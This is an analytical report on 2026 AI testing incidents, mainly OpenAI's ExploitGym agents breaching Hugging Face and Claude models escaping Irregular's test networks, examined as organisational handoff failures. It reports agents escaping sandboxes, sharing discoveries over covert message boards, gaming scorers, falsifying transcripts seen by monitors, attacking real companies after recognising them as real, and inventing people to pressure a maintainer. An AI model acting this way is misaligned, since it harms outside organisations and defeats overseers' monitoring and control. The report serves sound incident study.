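It is less clear whether telling the leaders would have prevented the break-in. They had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. If they had also known that agents were sharing discoveries, they would have had good reason to expect a second attempt by another route and to look for other places where agents could leave messages. But the evaluations restarted within two days, even though the leaders already had evidence of an administrator-level break-in on an internal service. Whoever approved that restart might have done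 so even knowing that agents were sharing discoveries. The evidence supports high confidence that the handoff failed, but at most medium confidence that repairing it would have prevented the harm.

Acting on the May observation would probably have helped more. OpenAI trained the research model during May and June, while the board and the route to the internet were open, and the model's agents used what they had learned there when they built the July board. If someone had closed both in late May, the agents would have lost a way out and several weeks of practice. By July, rebuilding the package service could remove the board, but the agents would still have been in the habit of looking for one. However, OpenAI also found agents improvising other channels during training, so closing this one might not have been enough.

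The decision of 27 June looks different because the responders found the board themselves. In their defence, a test that asks agents to break into software will sometimes set off security alerts when it is working properly. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had reviewed and rightly dismissed. But ExploitGym did not require isolated agents to exchange messages, so the discovery that they were doing so should have worried someone. If the on-call staff could order a stop and chose not to, this was a mistake of judgement. If they could only advise, the failure may belong under "person warned cannot act". OpenAI later promised clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may restart it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

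After 16 July, the gap in communication was between the two companies. OpenAI's staff asked how the attack had affected OpenAI, but not whether OpenAI had caused it. Hugging Face's evidence contained a clue, a server name, but OpenAI's report does not show when Hugging Face found the name or whether it could have recognised it. Sharing information faster would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the main intrusion had ended on 13 July, but it could have protected OpenAI, whose agents went on to attack the company's own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left behind.

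### Contributing factors that were not handoffs

OpenAI traces the agents' attempts to get out partly to training. Tools sometimes failed or files were missing, and agents could still earn a reward by interfering with their surroundings to get around the problem. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy the original instead, and received a high score. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the research model. Communication failures do not explain why the agents tried to get out, because a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour is a technical fault even if every team involved knows what the others are doing.

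The benchmark gave the agents further reason to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 problems, or 22%. Yet 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the July message board came from this group. If N is the number of problems discussed, the relative chance that an unsolved problem came up is

(0.93N / 198) / (0.07N / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved problem as one that some model had solved. They also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason more, and it let some reason far more than its customers can pay for. The ExploitGym paper had suggested that some of the problems might be impossible. OpenAI checked this during its investigation but does not say whether the staff who set up the evaluation had considered it. If they had not, an earlier handoff, from the benchmark's creators to its users, may have failed.

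OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that protect its commercial products. Some of this was necessary, since a filter that blocks hacking would prevent OpenAI from measuring how well a model can hack. It is less clear that the agents had to run without the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored its products' instructions and surrounding software.

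Monitoring had a similar gap. Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is limited evidence, because the company improved that version using what it learned from the same incident. A page would also have been only another warning, like the one the responders had on 27 June.

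Finally, many agents shared the same login for the package service, which made it easy for agents in separate environments to write where others could read. This helps explain the first board but not the second, because OpenAI removed the shared login from new work on 5 and 6 July and the agents used the second board without it.

### What the agents were trying to do

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside evidence about the agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the July board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of the 533 agents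 active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% soon joined, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They could already generate an answer to any of the problems, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI adds that its own version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The motive matters for prevention because removing answers from public websites would not have discouraged agents that could already generate their own.

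A second disagreement is about the records that monitors depend on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two groups may be describing different records. Until someone explains the difference, a clean log from these agents is only moderate evidence that nothing happened.

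OpenAI also describes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but it gives no example of an agent telling staff about the attack. A refusal posted only on the message board protects nobody, and neither of OpenAI's accounts shows whether the agents had any way to report what they saw.

### Three explanations

OpenAI says its models became more capable faster than it extended its safeguards to them. The technical report attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible problems, persistent models and messages from other agents. It says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post from the same day says they "should have" and lists weak escalation as one of the causes.

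The blog post's version fits the dates better. By 7 July, agents had already built one message board and reached the internet, and staff had seen signs of this twice, so a repeat was not very surprising. OpenAI already had monitors that could watch for it and was running them elsewhere. The models' new abilities explain why the attack was so fast and so large, but the gap in monitoring came from OpenAI's choice about where to use those monitors.

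Critics blame management and procedure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to large gaps in monitoring and governance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the episode a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to the failures in the models and the infrastructure. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list the missed chances of late May, 27 June and 5 July. These writers worked largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, so their agreement adds little evidence about who knew what.

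The employees' emails add evidence by describing a warning that reached people with authority, who then continued in order to meet a release date. The employees were also worried about monitoring, a safeguard OpenAI later regretted not having. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) concluded that OpenAI should replace its management.

That goes further than the emails can support. Reporters have seen them, but the public has not, so it is unclear which tests the employees meant or how specific their warnings were. The executives' reason applies more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model. OpenAI disputes that it was neglectful. According to a Chinese summary of the Times article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said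 that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns.

Three former employees said OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The dismissals came after the incident, so they cannot explain why earlier warnings failed, but they could affect whether staff feel safe passing on future warnings.

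A third group sees the models themselves as the main problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that anyone who treats the event as something other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. (A misaligned model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend.) The findings support this view, since hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as wrong, and better internal memos would not have changed what they were inclined to do.

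These explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the chain. Misalignment explains why there was something to warn about. The failed handoffs explain why the leaders on 5 July knew less than their colleagues. Poor judgement fits the executives' reply to the emails and perhaps the advice of 27 June. The critics' case is strongest on monitoring, where a warning and a decision can be matched to a missing safeguard. Their case is weaker when they treat every missed signal as the same kind of neglect, because the leaders could not have disregarded a message board that nobody had told them about. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues cannot settle this part of the dispute because it did not cover how OpenAI handled earlier warnings.

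### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not published what the team that saw the board in May did next. This is the largest gap in the published account, and each possibility would lead to a different classification.

| What the team may have done | Classification |
|---|---|
| Told nobody outside the team | Information is lost |
| Reported it as a research finding, while security staff would have treated it as a breach | Assumptions differ |
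| Looked for someone responsible for such reports and found nobody | Nobody owns the task |
| Told someone who could not stop the work | The person warned cannot act |
| Told someone who could stop the work and decided to continue | Not a handoff failure |

A September statement from OpenAI makes the second possibility plausible. OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications. For the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, it followed the usual procedure for a security incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the statement in covering a different case, in which OpenAI's agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had not announced that case because it considered the behaviour similar to examples it had already published.

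If staff sorted events this way in May, a report of an agent on a message board could have been filed as research while the security team waited for something that looked like a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the July attack mainly as a security issue. This shows how the two kinds of report could have become separated, but not that they did in May. The first row of the table fits the published facts equally well.

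Who had the authority to stop work is almost as unclear. According to 杨's summary, employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, handled many day-to-day security decisions. Their role does not establish that either heard about the May observation or the June alert. OpenAI has not disclosed who received the on-call staff's advice, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what the approver had read beforehand.

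Some unanswered technical questions also affect the classification. OpenAI says its monitors covered "many" of its largest training runs. If those included the research model's runs in May and June, either the monitors missed the message board or someone received an alert that OpenAI has not mentioned. If the research model's runs were not monitored, the problem was incomplete coverage. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot check whether the agents were given clear limits.

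Most of these answers would be in OpenAI's review of the processes that shaped its response, which was still under way when it published its findings in August. They may also come from outside the company. The Next Web reports that fifteen US states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena. The most useful documents to obtain would be the May team's messages and any replies.

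## Tracing failures between a lab and its outside partners

OpenAI ran its ExploitGym tests itself, so until the agents reached Hugging Face, its teams only had to warn each other. Labs also hire outside firms to build tests, and each company then knows only part of what is needed to run them safely. In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that the security firm Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online.

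Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model plays an attacker who must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from an invented company's network. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from hacking, and its prompts did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Outsiders' safety therefore depended heavily on the network being closed.

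### The harm and its discovery

Anthropic described three of the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed the fourth and gave more detail about the others, including the bulk download and the deleted records in the table.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
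| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into third parties' systems | Not yet analysed in depth; it attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a company's credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
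| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began looking for incidents and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

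This first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic used an AI agent to search them, and the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth incident in those transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It happened in January, but Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents were in April. The open connection had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

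Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

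Reading more transcripts would have been a slow way to find the problem. The first three incidents took up six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If someone had read 1,000 of those transcripts at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1000 ≈ 0.04

or 4%. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would have taken a minute, and would have revealed the connection wherever the machine had the same setting as in the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives another reason to check the connection directly. Ordinary security monitors flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, so a real attack is hard to pick out.

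### Two accounts of the open connection

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms and also to a "misconfiguration" that neither knew about. These are different failures. A misunderstanding would mean that Irregular intended the machines to be online while Anthropic thought they were offline. If both firms wanted the machines offline and someone set them up wrongly, the original mistake was technical, and the handoff failed because nobody had the job of checking the connection.

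Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which fits the second explanation. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) gives some support to the first. It cites a source who said that Irregular and the labs were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left each side unsure how the other expected the tests to run. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". An incident record can state with high confidence that a handoff failed, but it should leave the type of failure open between "assumptions differ" and "nobody owns the task".

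The companies also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular traces it to one test scenario, whose invented company shared its name with a little-known real website. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one. Anthropic, however, wrote that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only the Opus 4.7 incident involved a matching name. Irregular's account concentrates on that incident, so someone who read only that account might conclude that the main remedy was a better check on names. Such a check would not have protected the organisations that Mythos 5 and the research model attacked.

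The two companies' accounts also differ in emphasis, which affects who appears to be at fault. Irregular stresses that the instructions gave the target's addresses inside the test network and that nobody told the models to attack anything outside it. Anthropic stresses that the prompts set no limits on the search. Both statements can be true. Where the accounts agree, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent investigations, because the companies investigated together.

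### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable given their prompts. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identified two faults in the models: they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing (biased reasoning), and they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

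The best evidence for bias is that fresh copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the results of its actions differently. Anthropic showed them the results one at a time, without the surrounding context, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be probably real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of cases.

To test for recklessness, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited what it had just seen. Just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it admitted this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the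 package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

Another experiment weakens the case for one of the remedies Anthropic suggested in July, when it thought Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before an action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of work per run, so an instruction at the start would have come much earlier than that. The comparison is imperfect because the model had already begun to misbehave when the researchers added the reminder, and it might have acted differently with clear limits from the beginning.

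The research model's good behaviour was also weaker evidence than it had seemed, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. Irregular, however, writes that the matching-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real website was so poorly protected that most advanced models could break in. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it doesn't explain why a model would continue after recognising that the target is real.

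Anthropic still holds that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is compatible with its new diagnosis. Each attack required both an open connection and a model willing to use it against a system that might be real:

P(attack) = P(open connection) × P(attack, given an open connection)

Correcting either the handoff or the model's behaviour would have prevented the attack. An investigator who finds that a working handoff would have prevented the harm can easily take that as a full explanation and overlook the model's behaviour. Investigators therefore need to ask whether the harm would still have happened without each contributing factor, including factors that seem unimportant once the first has been found.

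The July postmortem stopped too early partly because Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, a week after it began investigating. Waiting until September would have withheld useful information from other labs. A better compromise is to publish the facts early and mark the diagnosis as provisional, with a list of the tests that could overturn it. The revision deserves some extra trust because it was against Anthropic's interest. The first version attributed much of the problem to a partner's test environment, while the revision attributed more of it to the product Anthropic sells.

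METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, but it does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate piece of METR's work. It relied solely on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. The incident investigation has much wider access, including to Anthropic's transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic does not mention access to Irregular's staff or records. Without that access, METR could say a good deal about the models but would have only Anthropic's evidence about the misunderstanding.

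### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had connected its test machines to the internet on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. As in the Irregular tests, the models ran without their usual filters against hacking.

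The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this incident was closer to a near miss than were the break-ins at outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

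Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates estimate the second term of the formula above for one difficult challenge, because the first term was 1 by design. They don't apply to Irregular's tests, where the tasks were different and most models stayed inside the simulation.

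UK AISI's decision to allow internet access was not a handoff failure. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Clearer limits might have helped, but OpenAI (2026) notes that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. It did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

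The alarm, by contrast, worked well. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. The handoff succeeded because the warning reached people who could end the test and did so. A month earlier, responders at OpenAI had also found agents misbehaving but advised that the run could continue.

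One part of this incident crossed between companies without involving any of their staff. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. UK AISI recorded unsanctioned actions by only two models, so the other agent was presumably Mythos 5. One lab's model made it easier for another's to misbehave, through a public website that neither lab controlled.

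Later research by UK AISI supports Anthropic's revised diagnosis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes everything as simulated.

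UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it does not conclude that better models would make closed networks unnecessary. The incident also shows that a connection can be open because nobody revisited a careful decision, as well as because a handoff failed.

### One supplier, several labs

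Irregular's test environment also let models from OpenAI, Meta and Google reach the internet. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular, and its spokesperson told Sabin that the company notified all relevant labs that month. This was another successful handoff, in which Anthropic's discovery reached its competitors through a supplier they shared.

The labs were slower to tell the public. OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website whose name matched the invented target, and had found and used credentials for it. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) two days later, after a news report. Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

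In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta's description does not indicate whether the model altered anything.

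Google, too, mentioned changes that its partner had made to its testing. Anthropic instead said it would make its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) likewise directed its questions at the lab, asking Meta's chief executive about the company's own containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Those are fair questions for any lab that hires a tester. Irregular controlled the network, but a lab decides whether to hand over a model with its filters off and what evidence of isolation to ask for first.

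Irregular argues that the labs' disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. That is sensible when counting causes, but several organisations suffered break-ins, and each break-in matters when counting harm. A researcher can record both counts by giving each case its own entry and linking them all to the same supplier. The cases are not independent evidence that testing partnerships fail.

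In October another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, was involved in three events that affected Epoch AI, a research organisation studying trends in AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents from an alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. The AI Incident Database's *Google DeepMind* page lists the case as one involving Google DeepMind as a developer.

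Epoch AI's report is unusual because it comes from the target, while most of the other disclosures came from labs and testers. A target can describe what reached its website, but to classify the failure, an investigator would also need to know what Trajectory Labs had told its agents and whether it had meant them to use the live web. Warnings about internet access during tests had been public for about two months by then, but most concerned hacking tests, and a firm running an alignment evaluation may not have thought they applied.

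### Why each company can leave the risk to another

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) helps explain how competent companies can leave such a gap. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that many AI systems work only because several organisations supply data, models and services to one another. Responsibility is spread among these organisations, and each can see only a limited distance along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A company may know its direct supplier well but almost nothing about how that supplier does its work.

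For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about responsible AI guidelines. Many engineers did not think the questions in the guidelines were theirs to answer, or felt they had no power to act on the answers. They often saw the work as belonging to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. The researchers link this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without understanding how they work. Modularity saves a great deal of effort, but makes it easy to treat the finished product's effects as someone else's concern.

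This account fits the Irregular case well but not perfectly. "No internet access" described the inside of Irregular's environment, and Anthropic repeated it to its models without testing it. But no public evidence shows that anyone at either company considered the connection and decided it was the other's problem. Each may have trusted the other. The supply chain also ran both ways, since Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular supplied the test. Each company could therefore see itself as the customer, who normally expects the supplier to have checked the goods.

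Neither study measures how often these arrangements cause harm, and 27 interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of accident rates. Widder and Nafus suggest that people should take responsibility for what they can see and influence from where they are, including their dealings with the next organisation, instead of trying to oversee a whole system. For Anthropic, that would have meant testing the connection from inside Irregular's environment, which a model working there was evidently able to do.

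### What contracts can repair

Contracts can assign some of this work. The table applies the four kinds of handoff failure to a lab and an outside tester. The terms are suggestions, not quotations from any company's contract.

| Failure | A contract term that could help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Information is lost | The tester announces every change to network settings | Nobody announces a change made by accident |
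| Assumptions differ | Both firms sign a list of what each machine can reach | The machines may not match the list |
| Nobody owns the task | A named person tests the connection before each batch of runs and sends the result to the other firm | The test takes time, and someone has to pay for it |
| The person warned cannot act | Staff at either firm may stop the test at once | This helps only if someone is watching |

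If a contract requires more checks without allowing more time, people may sign off on checks they haven't done. Irregular, for example, usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations.

The companies have promised measures of this kind. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, handles requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. Irregular plans to check invented names again before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the test is designed. Anthropic has set new requirements for partners that test unreleased models without filters. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular gave few details about the fixes it had already made, so outsiders cannot yet judge them.

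A contract can also specify who pays after an accident. That may encourage a tester to be careful, but a lab that can recover its losses from someone else has less reason to do its own checks. Even perfect terms would not have changed how Mythos 5 behaved once it was online.

The organisations that were broken into were not parties to these contracts and had not agreed to any test. An agreement between a lab and a tester would not normally give them a right to prompt notice or to see the evidence. Anthropic and Irregular say they notified the affected organisations, but Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them when it published its July account.

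Business relationships can slow the spread of information. Irregular delayed its own account until all the customers involved had commented publicly, out of respect for their disclosure processes. The delay probably did little damage, because Anthropic had already described the main problem on 30 July. If no customer had been willing to comment, waiting for them could have kept other labs and testers from learning about the problem at all.

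## Testing whether serious harm concentrates at handoffs

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems after a failed handoff with Irregular, but the company's three server faults of 2025 seem unrelated to any failed handoff. Single cases can therefore be quoted for or against the claim that serious AI incidents happen at handoffs, and testing it takes evidence about many incidents. The claim has three versions, which need different kinds of evidence. PRESENCE, the claim that most serious incidents include a failed handoff, needs a fair sample of incidents whose causes someone has coded by a fixed rule. CONCENTRATION, the claim that handoffs fail more often than comparable work inside a team, also needs a count of the work that went well. LEVERAGE, the claim that improving handoffs prevents more harm than equal effort elsewhere, needs trials of remedies.

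### Why PRESENCE is easy to satisfy

Almost any long chain of work crosses an organisational boundary somewhere. In an invented example, a product goes through six steps, and each step has a 0.3 probability of crossing a boundary, independently of the others. The probability of at least one crossing is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^6 ≈ 0.88

So 88% of these chains contain a crossing, whether or not they end in harm. With twelve steps, the figure is 99%.

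Not every crossing is a failed handoff, but an investigator who looks hard at one can often find a flaw, such as an unanswered message or an out-of-date document. If half of all crossings have such a flaw, 62% of the six-step chains contain at least one flawed handoff. Under a loose rule, PRESENCE would then be true of incidents, but also of successful launches. The strict rule, which counts only handoffs whose repair would probably have reduced the harm, avoids much of this problem but requires records that few incidents have.

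In medicine, a percentage like this has changed meaning as writers repeated it. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* attributes 80% of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs, along with two-thirds of "sentinel events", which include unexpected deaths and serious injuries. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* also gives a figure of about two-thirds, but as a share of communication errors, citing the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The original figure seems to have covered communication failures in general, not just failed handoffs. Anyone who quotes a similar percentage for AI should say what it is a percentage of.

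### What the large studies coded

Several studies have pooled hundreds or thousands of AI incidents. None of them coded organisational causes in a way that could test PRESENCE.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 entries from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: designing a system to do harm, misusing one meant for something else, and attacking one. The others are AI failures (errors, malfunctions and bias), failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where it is deployed. Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89. In another 48, it was impossible to tell whether someone had misused a model or built it to do harm.

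Several of these mechanisms could result from a failed handoff. In one of Hoffmann's examples, the testing company ETS used voice recognition software to find people who had taken an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and sent the list to the British government, which cancelled visas. Hoffmann treats this as a failure of human oversight and suggests the reviewers trusted the software too much. Someone studying handoffs would also ask what officials thought "invalid" meant, and whether ETS had told them how many tests the software had flagged.

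In another example, an algorithm in Arkansas set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It made mistakes for more than 19% of them, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann classifies this as an AI failure, but it might also be a case of a task that nobody owned. The study's "chain of harm" begins when someone deploys a system, so it leaves out earlier handoffs between a developer's data, model and testing teams.

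*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample, but it does not show whether serious harm concentrates at handoffs because its taxonomy does not cover causes. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from three public databases, with one news article representing each entry. They used a language model to extract what people did after each incident, and classified 6,893 entries by response, such as switching off a feature, suing, paying compensation or denying responsibility. The article was normally the first one linked to the entry, so many articles probably appeared before anyone had established a cause. The comparison by Gao and colleagues did not cover organisational causes either.

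*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. These inferences could give investigators useful leads, but a model can only guess at causes that a news story leaves out, and thousands of such guesses would not amount to a measurement. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to classify incidents across the whole AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm.

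Microsoft has the best records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, had access to the company's internal incident system, including engineers' discussions as they fixed each problem. They found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI between June 2020 and February 2024, and examined a smaller set of severe ones in depth. The root causes in this smaller set were infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' use of the service (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%).

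These are all technical or operational labels, and each incident received only one. The closest to a boundary failure is "cross-system bug", which engineers can fix only by changing several services. These bugs caused 6.3% of the incidents. The share involving failed handoffs could be lower or higher, because one team may own several services, and an operator's error may have begun with a message that never arrived. Reading the engineers' discussions might settle many such cases, but Chen and colleagues did not code them for failed handoffs.

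### Harms that fit the claim poorly

The claim barely applies to much deliberate harm. MIT tags about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentionally caused. If none of those involved a failed handoff, PRESENCE could be at most about 50%, even if every other incident involved one. The share of deliberate harm may also be growing. MIT's *Incident timeline* shows the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rising each year from 2021 to 2025.

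Some misuse does involve a handoff, for example when support staff notice the abuse but cannot get the account closed. But a person who makes an intimate deepfake with an app built for that purpose does not depend on anyone's failure to communicate. An online shop that rigs search results in favour of its own products does not either, and better communication between its teams would only help it do so more efficiently. Hoffmann says that Amazon India and two South Korean companies have faced accusations of such rigging.

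In other cases, the person in charge knows about the risk and accepts it. OpenAI launched its sycophantic update despite testers' unease, and Cruise's leaders kept their cars on the road after engineers had raised the question of stopping. Faults can also begin and end inside one team, as Anthropic's server faults may have. If an analyst counted all of these as handoff failures, the definition would be so broad that no incident could count against the claim that serious harm concentrates at handoffs.

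PRESENCE is more plausible if limited to unintended harms from systems that several teams or companies built and operated together. Even for these harms, nobody has coded a representative sample under a strict rule.

### CONCENTRATION needs a denominator

Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents involve a failed handoff and the other 40 come from failures inside a single team. These figures are invented too. To find out whether handoffs are riskier, an analyst also has to know how much of the work crosses a boundary. If s is the share of incidents that involve a failed handoff, and q is the share of all work steps that cross a boundary, then the failure rate for handoffs divided by the rate for other steps is

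rate ratio = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − q) / q]

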